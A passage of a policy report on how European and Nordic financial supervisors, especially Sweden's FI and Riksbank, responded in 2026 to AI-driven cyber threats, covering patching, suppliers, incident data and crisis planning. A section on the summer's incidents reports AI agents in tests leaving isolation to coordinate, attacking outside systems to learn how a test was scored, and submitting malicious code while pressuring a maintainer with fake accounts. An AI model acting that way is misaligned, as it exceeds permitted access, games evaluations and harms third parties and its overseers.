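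Buch asked each bank for a plan with concrete measures, the resources to carry them out, clear responsibilities and a timetable. In the short term, banks should patch faster and in larger volumes, improve their monitoring, and check that their suppliers can keep up. They should start with internet-facing systems. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology, divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and strengthen their ability to recover.

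In an annex, Buch asked boards to assess whether they had enough money, staff and tools for this work. Banks also needed procedures for approving urgent changes quickly without destabilising their services, and contracts that required suppliers to act just as quickly. If a contract gives a supplier two weeks to install a patch, the bank cannot count on having it within a day.

Buch also told banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for example in the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test. This may be the most useful request in the letter, because it concerns known problems and doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. FI had found a similar backlog at Swedish firms in 2022.

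The ECB reduced some of its other demands in return. It moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and said it would consider adjusting inspections and less relevant repair work case by case. This partly answers the objection that writing action plans takes security staff away from patching.

Each bank had to send its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national supervisors responsible for that bank. The team would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The comparison could show supervisors that a target is less ambitious than it looks. For example, a bank might plan to install critical patches within five days when most similar banks have promised to do so within two.

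The letter created no new legal duty, because Buch based her requests on DORA. But a bank would find it hard to ignore an authority that inspects it and sets part of its capital requirement. The law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of supervisory expectations in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The ESRB welcomed the letter in the press release announcing the warning.

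### Nordea and the Baltic subsidiaries

Sweden is outside the banking union, but the letter should still cover a large part of the banking that Swedes use or own. Buch addressed it to all "significant institutions" without naming any. A bank generally counts as significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets or is one of the largest in its country.

Nordea moved its head office from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018 and came under direct ECB supervision. It serves its Swedish customers through a branch, which is legally part of the Finnish bank. SEB and Swedbank have their head offices in Sweden, but their subsidiaries are among the largest banks in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all use the euro. The October deadline should therefore have applied to Nordea and to those subsidiaries, but not to the parent companies of SEB and Swedbank.

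As a result, two people in Stockholm who send each other money may use banks that face different demands. Nordea's supervisor had set a deadline for a plan, while Swedbank's had asked the bank to prioritise the risk.

The ECB may also influence the Swedish parents indirectly, to some extent. If a Baltic subsidiary runs on systems that its parent operates in Sweden, the subsidiary's plan is of little use unless it covers how quickly the parent patches those systems. The parent would then have to give its subsidiary, and through it the ECB, information that FI had not asked for in July. The size of this effect depends on how much IT each group shares.

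### What the European Supervisory Authorities added

The ECB letter left out insurers, fund managers, payment firms and smaller banks, but the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) addressed the whole financial sector on 31 July. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) encouraged firms to adjust their IT risk management in three areas: prevention, detection and management.

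The ESAs advised firms to begin prevention with a complete and current inventory of IT assets, including AI components. They also advised firms to keep their source code confidential, since an AI model can search leaked code for flaws. For detection, they wanted firms to move from periodic checks towards continuous monitoring, because an annual penetration test may miss a weakness that attackers can find and use the same week.

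On management, the ESAs wanted firms to plan for several systems failing at once. Many recovery plans are designed for one system failing while the others keep working. A bank might plan to restore its payment records from a backup, for example, but the backup won't help if it runs on the same software and attackers have exploited the same flaw there. The ESAs therefore advised firms to make sure backups were not exposed to the same risks as the main systems.

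They also gave some guidance on how to balance the risks of patching too fast and too slowly, which the ESRB had left open. They suggested that firms look into automatic patching for high-risk systems, with clear criteria for which patches and systems to include, sufficient testing, and a way to reverse a patch that goes wrong. For example, a bank could install patches for its public website automatically overnight and return to the previous version if customers could no longer log in. Being able to reverse a patch makes fast patching less dangerous, but this approach works less well for an old payment system where staff cannot easily undo a change.

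The ESAs set no deadlines. They described the measures as examples, not additional requirements, and told firms to take their size and risk into account. A small fund manager might start with basic scanning and two-step login, while a large bank would also test itself against simulated AI-driven attacks. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves firms much room to decide that the cheaper measures are enough.

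The ESAs repeated much of what the ESRB had asked of national supervisors, but they also wanted firms to review how much risk their boards were willing to accept. A bank's board might, for instance, limit how many days an internet-facing system can run with a known critical flaw. FI could then check whether the bank kept to its own limit, which is easier than judging whether a patching policy is "appropriate".

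Because DORA applies in Sweden, the ESAs' statement was relevant to Swedish firms in a way that the ECB letter was not. It gave FI a common European description of good practice, but FI still had to decide how firmly to insist that firms follow it.

### The critical IT providers

DORA also makes the ESAs responsible for overseeing critical IT providers. They named 19 technology companies as critical providers in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In their July statement, the ESAs said they had asked the relevant providers how they were identifying and managing the risks from frontier AI, and how they were using the new models themselves.

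The ESAs used the answers in their yearly risk assessment and in setting priorities for 2027. They had begun to add AI-related risks to their methods for examining providers, and expected to cover them in examinations that year. A Swedish bank cannot patch its cloud provider's servers, so better security at the provider may protect the bank more than anything it can do itself.

This work is slow compared with the threat. Months could pass between the first conversation with a provider and an examination, and the best AI models improved a great deal between April and December 2026. The oversight may also not cover the AI developers. Insurance Journal reported that Verena Ross of the securities markets authority declined in April to comment on whether they might join the list of critical providers.

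### Denmark's seven expectations

Denmark is the closest comparison with Sweden, because it is also in the EU but outside both the euro and the banking union. Its supervisor, Finanstilsynet, could therefore choose its own response, as FI could. On 21 August it warned directly for the first time that AI could strengthen the cyber threat to finance, according to *Truslen fra AI stiger* ("The threat from AI is rising"; Vestergaard, 2026). It thought even the plans firms had made before the summer holidays might already need reviewing.

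The supervisor set out seven expectations, according to Global Relay's *How can Nordics firms stay ahead of frontier AI risk?* (2026). Global Relay sells compliance software, so it has an interest in making regulatory pressure sound serious. However, the expectations it describes closely resemble those of other authorities.

Denmark's supervisor wanted firms to map how they use AI and what risks this creates. An insurer might discover, for example, that a claims program it bought years ago now sends customers' letters to an outside AI model after a routine update. The supervisor also wanted the board and senior managers to be clearly responsible for AI risk, as part of the firm's existing IT risk management, and managers to understand the firm's vulnerabilities clearly. A director who sees only a monthly report that "patching is on schedule" may not know that the schedule leaves critical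 flaws open for three weeks.

The supervisor expected firms to adapt their routines for monitoring vulnerabilities and installing patches to the faster pace of attacks. It also expected them to cover AI-driven attacks in their response and recovery plans and to test those plans. Firms should have enough cybersecurity expertise, in-house or external, and share knowledge with others in the sector. Sharing helps most when attackers reuse a method, since the first bank they hit can warn the rest.

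These expectations are more specific than the Swedish appeals of July. A small Danish firm could use them as a list of tasks, whereas FI and the Riksbank referred firms to the NCSC for the details. The Danish supervisor's expectations also cover firms' own use of AI, and it said it would analyse that use and its risks across the sector in the second half of 2026. It linked its expectations to DORA, which FI and the Riksbank did not mention in their appeals.

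Denmark had also begun sector-wide testing. On 3 July, before the ESRB published its warning, the Danish FSA's *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks* (2026) reported on a joint stress test with the central bank and key firms. The participants tested how well the sector could respond to cyberattacks together, which a bank cannot learn by testing only its own systems.

B.T.'s *Nationalbanken advarer mod truslen fra AI* (2026) ("The central bank warns of the threat from AI") reported on 1 December that the Danish central bank had returned to the subject in its half-yearly stability review. The bank's governor, Ulrik Nødgaard, said attackers could now work faster, more cheaply and on a much larger scale. The bank pointed out that financial firms often share suppliers and infrastructure, the same weakness FI had described in Sweden since 2021.

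### Norway, Finland and the early movers

Norway is not an EU member, but its central bank and supervisor take part in the ESRB's work. In Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models* (2026), the two authorities supported the warning. They expected firms to keep their systems up to date, be able to install many patches, and keep control of outsourced IT work. They would follow this up in their ordinary supervision.

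The Norwegian appeal was much like the Swedish one in form. In both, a central bank and a supervisor spoke jointly and set no date. The Norwegian authorities were somewhat more precise about patching capacity. A bank with an excellent patching policy can still fall behind if too few people know how to install the patches.

Norwegian authorities had also written about the risk earlier. The supervisor covered it in its risk and vulnerability analysis on 4 May and again in June, and Norges Bank covered it in its financial infrastructure report on 10 June. The industry association Finance Norway had advised its members in April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos.

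Finland uses the euro, so the ECB letter covers its largest banks, including Nordea. The Finnish supervisor oversees smaller banks, insurers and most other financial firms under DORA, and the ESAs' statement provides the common European guidance for them. A Finnish insurer is therefore in much the same position as a Swedish one, even though the two countries' largest banks face different demands.

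On 15 June, ten days before the ESRB adopted its warning, Belgium's markets supervisor, the FSMA, published *Impact of 'Frontier AI systems' on cyber risk* (2026). The FSMA told firms that had considered themselves unlikely targets because of their size or business to reconsider, and encouraged firms outside DORA to follow its recommendations too. The Swedish appeals contained no such message for small firms, which may have the most reason to believe they are unlikely to be attacked.

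In *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026), Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, asked firms to review the ESRB's warning carefully. It also described problems it had found at the firms it supervises, which are harder for a bank to dismiss than a general warning. In most cases, firms did not scan for vulnerabilities often enough and fixed them too late. Many also failed to review their network security as often as the rules required.

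### Where Sweden fits

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published a wider comparison in September. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reviewed how authorities in Europe, Asia, North America, Africa and Australia had responded. It found that instead of writing special rules for AI-driven attacks, supervisors mostly wanted firms to do familiar security work faster and more intensively.

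Crisanto and colleagues grouped the responses by theme. Authorities wanted boards to decide more quickly, firms to patch faster, and banks to recover sooner from successful attacks. They also paid attention to suppliers and information sharing, and adjusted their demands to each firm's size.

The emphasis on patching is justified. The authors cite figures from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, showing that attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by using stolen login details in 13%. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures cover many industries, so banks may do better.

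The paper's list of national responses does not include Sweden, but the July appeals fit most of the themes. The main exceptions were suppliers and adjusting demands to the size of the firm.

However, these themes show what authorities asked for but little about how hard they pressed for it. A speech calling for faster patching and a letter demanding a plan by October can both count as support for faster patching. Sweden's July response was among the less forceful ones, close to Norway's and much weaker than the ECB's.

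Germany's supervisor, BaFin, created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. This method would also suit FI. Shorter inspections would miss some problems, but they would let FI do more than the two or so cybersecurity reviews a year it had staff for in 2022.

Spain's central bank put more weight on the risk of hurried changes. It asked banks to respond faster to vulnerabilities, but also to strengthen quality control when they develop and introduce software. In Britain, a joint group of authorities and financial firms expected the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. Banks can work that fast and strengthen quality control only if they automate much of their testing or hire more people to do it.

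Crisanto and colleagues present the national measures as responses to Mythos Preview, and list the ESRB's warning alongside them. Mythos Preview seems to explain the timing better than the warning does. The model's arrival in April prompted authorities in many countries to act, and the ESRB gave European supervisors a common account of why the risk could become systemic.

### Deadlines and their effects

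The table compares the main responses relevant to Sweden and its neighbours. FI's next step after the July appeal was to review how firms protect themselves, as Realtid reported on 29 September in *FI granskar bankernas skydd mot AI-hotet* (2026) ("FI examines banks' protection against the AI threat").

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Form | Addressees | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
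| ECB Banking Supervision | 7 July | Letter to chief executives | About 110 large banks | Action plan by 31 October | Supervisors monitor each plan and compare all of them |
| FI and the Riksbank | 7 July | Joint appeal | Swedish financial firms | None | FI review, announced in September |
| Norges Bank and Norway's supervisor | 7 July or later | Joint statement of support | Norwegian financial firms | None | Ordinary supervision |
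| European Supervisory Authorities | 31 July | Joint statement with examples | Financial firms and national supervisors | None | Examinations of critical IT providers in 2027 |
| Danish supervisor | 21 August | Risk report with seven expectations | Danish financial firms | None reported | Analysis of AI use in the second half of the year |

FI and the Riksbank made their broader appeal on the day of the warning, 45 days before the Danish supervisor set out its expectations. News of FI's review did not come until 84 days after the appeal. The ECB gave its banks 116 days to produce a plan, so FI had begun its review about a month before those plans were due.

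Even a weak plan contains commitments that the ECB can hold a bank to, such as a date for replacing an old server. A similar request from FI would probably have placed little burden on the largest Swedish banks, particularly if FI had postponed other reporting as the ECB did.

It is too early to tell which approach made banks safer. The ECB's plans were due only five weeks before early December, and some of the measures Buch asked for, such as replacing old systems, take years. Supervisors would need to compare how quickly banks installed critical patches before and after July, and how quickly they restored services after an incident. Counting successful attacks could mislead, because attackers may prefer some countries for political reasons and banks with better monitoring discover more break-ins.

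SEB and Swedbank could offer an unusually good comparison because each has a parent under FI and subsidiaries that should be under the ECB. If the subsidiaries started patching faster and their parents did not, the ECB's deadline would be a likely reason. But if a group runs its Swedish and Baltic operations on the same systems, a plan written for the ECB could also speed up patching in Stockholm, and the figures would then not show the difference between the two supervisors' methods.

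## FI's inspections and first findings, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, FI announced that it would examine how Swedish banks, insurers and financial infrastructure companies protect themselves against cyberattacks that use advanced AI models. It gave its first results in a stability report on 24 November. The firms knew about the threat but had mainly reinforced their existing defences. FI also reported that almost half of the serious IT incidents at financial firms involved an outside supplier.

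### From appeal to inspection

Karlgren (2026) reports in *FI granskar nya cyberhot från AI-modeller* ("FI examines new cyber threats from AI models") that FI had been meeting firms since the spring to discuss the threat. In September, FI said its staff would visit firms. It also pointed to firms' far-reaching duties under DORA, which it had not mentioned in its July appeals. Firms could therefore face sanctions after a visit, but not for ignoring an appeal.

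Erik Wingstrand, who heads FI's supervision of IT risks, said the purpose was to get a better picture of how firms viewed the threat and what they were doing about it, now and in the longer term. He stressed that firms themselves were responsible for being able to handle the attacks. Realtid reported that when the news agency TT asked whether firms needed to take AI more seriously, he answered that they might need to take further measures. In FI's announcement, he said that firms were already taking the matter very seriously.

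Visits should give FI better evidence than its spring review, in which 50 firms graded themselves. A bank may state in a questionnaire that it installs critical patches within three days, but an inspector can check the log of the last ten patches and might find that the typical delay was twelve days. The inspector can also name a piece of software and ask staff to list every server that runs it. If that takes two days, the bank's inventory will be of little help in an emergency.

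The review was narrower than the July appeal, which FI and the Riksbank had addressed to financial institutions in general. FI did not list payment firms or fund managers among the firms it would examine. Starting with banks, insurers and infrastructure companies is reasonable, because a successful attack on a large bank or a clearing house could do the most damage to the financial system. But without inspections, the appeal probably does little for small payment firms.

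The ESRB had asked supervisors to reflect the AI risk in their work, and the review did so, but FI also had other reasons to act. In May it had warned that it might investigate individual firms, because most of those it had reviewed lacked complete recovery plans. By September it also had several new examples of what AI models could do without being told to.

### The summer's incidents with AI agents

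In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

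The same month, in a test by the British institute AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that tests at Anthropic and Meta also led to unauthorised activity against outside systems. Shortly before FI's announcement, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models over safety concerns, then resumed it on 1 October.

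None of these incidents involved a Swedish bank, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The incidents are still relevant to how banks should prepare. A bank usually asks who would want to attack it and why, but an agent may attack a company just because its systems stand in the way of the agent's task. The AISI case also shows how malicious code could reach banks that nobody has targeted. If a maintainer accepts the code into a widely used project, banks may install it with the next update.

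Financial authorities outside Sweden were drawing similar conclusions. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, called AI-driven cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin reported that Bailey asked firms to prepare for disruption that affects several of them at once.

### Stronger versions of the same defences

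FI published its preliminary results eight weeks after it announced the review. It found that firms knew about the threat and had mostly reinforced their existing protection, according to Colliander (2026) in *FI: Externa leverantörer bakom nästan hälften av it-incidenterna* ("FI: External suppliers behind nearly half of IT incidents").

This is a sensible way to start, because by late November the British cyber authorities had seen attackers use AI mainly to exploit old, known weaknesses. Ordinary security work can fix those, and a bank is safer from such attacks if it patches faster, scans its systems more often and requires two-step login everywhere.

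A bank that does more of the same can still fall behind if the threat grows faster. In the earlier patching example, a bank could test 10 critical patches a week while 25 arrived. If it spent heavily to double its testing staff and could handle 20 a week, the backlog would grow more slowly, but it would still grow by 5 a week and reach 60 untested patches after twelve weeks. To get ahead, the bank would have to change its methods, for instance by automating tests for simple systems or disconnecting systems that do not need to face the internet.

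Figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggest that the time available is shrinking. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had barely managed to close a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points in a year, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* ("AI attacks on banks increase"). Better patching alone would not have protected a bank where attackers exploited a vulnerability before a patch existed.

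The Bank of England drew a stronger conclusion than FI had from its preliminary results. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks, and her staff were working with banks on extensive recovery plans. FI's director general had made much the same point in July.

If attackers corrupt both a bank's payment system and its backup, better monitoring may reveal the damage an hour earlier, but restoring payments depends on having a clean copy of the bank's records and having practised rebuilding the system on empty machines. Most firms in FI's spring review lacked complete plans for this kind of recovery. FI's result is fairly encouraging if "reinforcing existing defences" included finishing those plans, but the most serious gap from May may remain if firms mostly bought more protection against break-ins.

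### The incident reports

Finansinspektionen subtitled its November report *Operativ motståndskraft allt viktigare* ("Operational resilience increasingly important"). FI judged the Swedish financial system stable and resilient, but much of the report concerned IT disruptions. FI had a new source of data on these disruptions, the incident reports that DORA requires.

According to Colliander, 48.7% of the serious IT incidents that firms reported between April 2025 and mid-October 2026 involved an outside IT supplier. In May, FI had described the share only as considerable. The most common root cause was a fault in firms' internal systems. Malicious acts accounted for only a small share of incidents, and most of the cyberattacks were denial-of-service attacks.

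Suppliers were involved in almost half of the incidents, and internal faults were the leading cause. These findings are compatible because an incident can involve a supplier even when the fault is internal. For example, a bank's staff might make a mistake when connecting its app to a supplier's login service, leaving customers unable to log in. Internal faults can also be the most common cause while accounting for less than half of all incidents.

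The Swedish share is not comparable with the much lower figure for euro area banks, where one in five cyber incidents begins with an outside supplier. FI counted all serious IT incidents, including ordinary breakdowns, at many types of firm. Its share also includes every incident that involved a supplier, not only those that began with one.

The quality of the data depends on how well firms investigate their own failures. In a separate study of operational risk at banks and credit companies, FI found that some firms had no systematic way to learn from their own incidents or from events elsewhere, according to GRC Report's *Swedish Regulator Says Banks Need to Sharpen Operational Risk Management*. Such a firm may restart a failed server, report a system fault and never find out why the server failed. FI also wanted firms to better understand how their IT systems depend on one another. Otherwise,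 a firm may blame its own system for a failure that began at a supplier's supplier.

During the summer, the European Supervisory Authorities published EU-wide incident data. FI responded that firms had to deal more systematically with both internal shortcomings and dependence on others, Realtid reported. The Swedish figures support that advice, because internal shortcomings are the most common cause of incidents and nearly half of incidents involve suppliers.

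### Why few attacks do not mean a low threat

FI warned against concluding from these figures that the threat was low. Attackers may spend a long time mapping a bank's systems and securing a position inside them before they do any damage, and the bank can't report them until it notices them. A denial-of-service attack can also be a diversion. While the bank's staff work to restore the website, the attackers try to enter somewhere else, and the bank may report the denial-of-service attack without knowing about the other one.

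Reporting threats is also voluntary, so if a bank discovers intruders before they do any harm, FI may never hear of it.

FI's data describe ordinary IT problems well, but the period they cover also makes them a poor test of whether AI has made attacks more common. The data span about 18 and a half months, and roughly two-thirds of that time had passed before the models that alarmed supervisors began to appear, with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The British authorities dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so only about the last six weeks of the data cover it.

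A count of incidents also doesn't measure the damage, because FI's statistics would count a large theft as one incident, the same as an app that was down for a morning. FI's example was the theft of crypto-assets worth more than $6 billion from the crypto exchange Binance in late October. The FBI attributed it to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. According to Binance, somebody posing as a project manager contacted one of its software engineers through a job site and sent the engineer a work test that contained malicious code.

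The Binance theft shows how much one attack can cost, but it is a weaker example of the AI threat. Binance says the attackers got in by deceiving an employee, a method that predates advanced AI. Attacks on several large South Korean banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank, are a closer parallel for Swedish banks. They exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools, according to Colliander's October article. They stole data but did not stop payments, so even this case falls well short of the systemic crisis the ESRB described.

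FI concluded in November that the probability of a cyberattack affecting the whole financial system had increased. It reasoned that AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities, and sometimes develop a working method of attack, with little human guidance. Several agents can also work in parallel, which makes attacks more numerous and lets them happen at the same time.

A group of five skilled criminals can work on only a few banks at once, but the number of AI agents it can run depends mostly on its budget. In AISI's December test, a typical run by the better model cost $168. At that price, one attempt at each of 100 firms would cost $16,800. Most attempts against well-defended banks might fail, but a few successes on the same day would be enough to cause the simultaneous disruption that supervisors fear. FI shared the ESRB's view that AI would favour attackers in the short to medium term.

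### Suppliers and their AI agents

FI found that Swedish financial firms rely on thousands of IT suppliers. Most suppliers serve only a few financial firms, but about one in ten has at least 50 contracts with more than 20 firms in total. Some incidents had already hit several firms at once.

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, one in ten is 200 suppliers. Only the 19 critical IT providers face direct European oversight. Many of the 200 may provide unimportant tools, such as one for booking meeting rooms. But a failure at some of them could stop important services at 20 firms, even though these suppliers are too small for European supervisors to notice. FI can reach them mainly through the financial firms that use them.

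FI also identified outsourced services where an outage could have significant consequences, the contracts were complex, the supplier was hard to replace, and the firm had too little control over the supplier. FI said it would pay particular attention to such cases. A bank in this position cannot simply threaten to leave, because moving its customer records to another company may take years. It can still negotiate for faster patching when the contract is due for renewal, and prepare a basic version of the service that runs without the supplier.

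The total number of departures from sound risk management that FI identified had generally increased, but departures in the management of supplier risk had decreased at the firms most important to the financial sector and to Sweden's total defence (its combined military and civil defence). The overall increase may partly reflect closer scrutiny, since FI had questioned 50 firms about DORA in the spring. The decrease at the most important firms is more encouraging, because closer scrutiny would tend to raise the number.

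FI warned that an IT supplier could create a concentrated risk by using its own AI agents with broad access to customers' systems. Suppose a supplier looks after servers for 20 banks and gives one agent administrator rights on all of them so that it can install updates overnight. An attacker who takes control of that agent gets access to all the banks' servers. The agent could also make the same mistake at every bank before anyone arrives at work, whereas a human technician would probably notice it after the first bank or two.

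A bank can reduce this risk by using its contract to require that the supplier use a separate account for each customer, give the agent no more access than each task needs, and have a human approve changes to the payment system. But the bank first has to know about the agent, and a supplier that signed its contract in 2023 may have introduced agents since then without telling its customers. The summer's incidents are another reason to limit an agent's access, because agents in tests attacked outside systems even though no attacker had taken control of them.

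### From the warning to DORA to inspections

DORA is not organised around the four weak areas the ESRB named. Finansinspektionen's *Nya och ändrade föreskrifter och allmänna råd till följd av Dora-förordningen* (2024) ("New and amended regulations and general guidelines following the DORA regulation") divides DORA's rules into IT risk management, incident reporting, testing, supplier risk and information sharing. The table matches the ESRB's areas to the relevant DORA articles and FI's work in 2026.

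| Weak area in the warning | Main DORA articles | What FI has examined | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix flaws | 8, 9 and 13 | IT inventories in the spring; AI-related measures in the autumn | No deadline for installing patches |
| Testing and detection | 10 and 24 to 27 | Firms' own accounts of their testing in the spring | Simulated attacks on live systems only at selected firms |
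| Concentration | 28 to 30, and 31 to 42 for critical providers | Supplier contracts and suppliers' part in incidents | Little power over AI developers |
| Authorities' ability to adapt | None that places a duty on firms | FI added an AI review to its plans for the year | No measure of whether FI keeps pace |

No rule sets a deadline for installing critical patches, so if FI's staff find that a bank takes ten days, they have to argue that this is too slow for the current threat. That argument would be easier to make if FI had told firms beforehand roughly how fast it expected them to be.

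Three years may pass between two simulated attacks on a firm's live systems. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time. Such a trend is unreliable over three years, but even much slower growth would make the first test's results out of date well before the second. Firms can run cheaper tests of their own with AI in the meantime.

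FI now has evidence of which suppliers many firms share, but its power to address this concentration is limited. It can make each bank improve its contract and exit plan, but 20 banks with good exit plans may all try to move to the same alternative supplier in the same week. Before a bank signs a contract for an important service, DORA requires it to consider its own dependence on the supplier, but not how much other banks already depend on that supplier.

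The ESRB's last area concerns FI itself. In February 2026 FI did not treat AI-driven attacks as a separate priority, but by September it was preparing site visits about them. It adapted quickly for an authority, but more slowly than AI models progressed. FI has about 700 employees for all its work, from consumer protection to market abuse, so it can visit only some of the firms each year.

Two parts of DORA apply to all these areas. Articles 11 and 12 cover recovery and backups, which limit the damage whichever weakness attackers exploit, and include the plans that most firms lacked in the spring. Article 45 allows firms to share information about threats but does not require it, so a bank can legally keep quiet to protect its reputation.

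FI was more direct about another long-term threat, quantum computing. Quantum computers may eventually be able to break today's encryption, and attackers may already be collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. According to Colliander, FI told a number of firms that it would follow up on their move to quantum-resistant encryption. FI could also tell the firms whose recovery plans were incomplete in May that it will follow up on their progress.

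### The new survey of AI use

During the autumn, FI also surveyed about 270 financial firms on how they use AI. It expected to finish the analysis in December and had not published any results by the start of that month. The sample is close in size to the 278 firms FI approached in 2024 for *AI increasingly common in the financial sector*, so a comparison should show how much has changed if FI has kept some of the questions.

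FI could usefully compare firms' current use of AI for defence with 2024, when only one of the 83 applications that firms described was for cybersecurity. If the number is still very low, it would fit FI's preliminary finding that firms have mainly strengthened what they already had. A large increase would suggest that some firms have changed their methods, though it would not show whether the tools work. FI could also learn how many firms know whether their suppliers use AI agents.

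Finland's supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, has already published a similar survey, *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistyy nopeasti finanssisektorilla* (2026) ("AI use is spreading rapidly in the financial sector"). Of the firms that responded, 93% used AI or planned to introduce it within two years. In the Swedish survey of 2024, 68% were using or developing AI systems, or were running or planning experiments. The higher Finnish figure does not show that Finland is ahead, because the Finnish survey covered plans for the next two years rather than one, and firms everywhere adopted a great deal of AI between the two surveys.

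### FI's proposed role under the AI Act

FI is also likely to supervise some of the AI that banks use. A government inquiry proposed that the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority have main responsibility for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, and that FI do so in the financial sector. FI supported the proposal, according to *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* ("FI prepares to examine banks' AI") (Colliander, 2026). In the spring the government said it intended to give FI the task and proposed more money for FI to do it.

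The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan will have to control the quality of its data, document the system, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. Colliander wrote in August that these requirements had applied since the 2nd of that month, but the EU had already postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others.

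These rules would give FI little help against the attacks it began to examine in September, because they cover the models banks use to assess customers and FI has no control over the models criminals use. Enforcing the rules may still compete with cyber defence for staff, since both require people who understand how AI systems work and fail. The postponement gives FI another year to put those people on cyber defence first.

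## The Riksbank and crisis planning for the whole sector, July to December 2026

FI's visits can make individual firms harder to attack, but the ESRB had warned that firms could not solve the problem alone. Since 1 July 2026, Sweden has had a crisis management function, led by the Riksbank, for serious disruptions to the financial system. Authorities and payment firms take part and must share the information it needs, but it cannot give them orders. It also has little influence over foreign software makers and AI developers.

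### The crisis management function

The crisis management function started six days before the ESRB published its warning, so it was not a response to the warning. The Riksbank's *A new function for operational crisis management in the financial sector* (2026) listed the function's aims as a clearer division of responsibilities, closer cooperation between authorities and firms, and better information sharing.

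Its legal basis is an amendment to the Sveriges Riksbank Act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2022:1568) om Sveriges riksbank* (2026), issued on 28 May. The function must plan for and handle serious operational disruptions in peacetime and at heightened alert, the state of readiness that Sweden can declare when war threatens.

The government explained the need for the new function in its bill, *En ny funktion för operativ krishantering i den finansiella sektorn* ("A new function for operational crisis management in the financial sector"). A disruption that stops vital financial services can quickly cause a crisis in society, even if it is not necessarily a financial crisis. For example, a bank with plenty of capital may still leave its customers unable to buy food if its payment system is down.

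The permanent members are the Riksbank, FI, the National Debt Office and two groups of companies. The Debt Office belongs because it runs the deposit guarantee and handles failing banks. Companies of particular importance for payments belong automatically, and the Riksbank can issue rules on which activities count. The second group is companies whose systems the Riksbank oversees and which it chooses to include. They can appeal against that decision in an administrative court. The Riksbank may also invite anyone else with useful knowledge or resources, such as the NCSC or a cloud provider.

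Most insurers probably fall outside the permanent membership, since they do not run payment systems or carry out many payments for others. They belong to a wider preparedness sector led by Finansinspektionen. In May, it reported that it had published planning guidance for financial firms, identified which of them are important for total defence and set up a function to monitor the sector. The Riksbank answers to parliament, not the government, so it cannot formally join this sector and takes part voluntarily.

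The amended act puts firmer demands on payment firms than the July appeals did. A firm that is particularly important for payments must prepare to keep payments running in a crisis, take part in the function, and make sure its staff get the training and exercises they need. The Riksbank monitors whether firms meet these requirements.

Members must also give each other the information the function needs. They may withhold it only if a secrecy rule applies and the interest that rule protects outweighs the need to share. A bank that finds an intruder in a login service that other members use could therefore have to tell them, whereas DORA leaves such sharing voluntary.

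Banks might hesitate to describe their weaknesses to Swedish authorities, whose documents are public by default. According to a committee report from Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, secrecy therefore protects private interests when the authorities work within the function. The act also forbids participating firms from disclosing or exploiting what they learn about each other's business.

The function does not take over any formal powers from its members. The Riksbank accepted in its consultation reply, *En ny funktion för operativ krishantering i den finansiella sektorn* (2025), that no single authority would house the function. It referred to the principle of responsibility, under which whoever runs a service in normal times also runs it in a crisis. This is sensible for repairs, since a bank's own technicians know its systems best, but less helpful if members disagree about what to do.

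### If a payment system failed

Suppose the company that processes salary payments discovers on payday that somebody has altered its records. It stops its system, and hundreds of thousands of people do not get paid.

The company remains responsible for removing the attackers and repairing the system. The Riksbank, FI and the Debt Office jointly assess whether to activate the function. They can activate it for a potential disruption as well as a confirmed one, so they need not wait until they know how far the attack has spread. The Riksbank then chairs it, and the members adjust who takes part to suit the situation. In this case they might invite the NCSC and the company's IT supplier.

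The members then share what they know. One bank may have noticed strange payment files the day before, while another may have a clean copy of the salary list. They also need to agree on how to restart. If an employer with 1,000 staff stops waiting and pays SEK 30 million in salaries by another route, and the repaired system then processes the original payments, the staff get paid twice. The banks can avoid this by agreeing on a time after which they will cancel the original payments.

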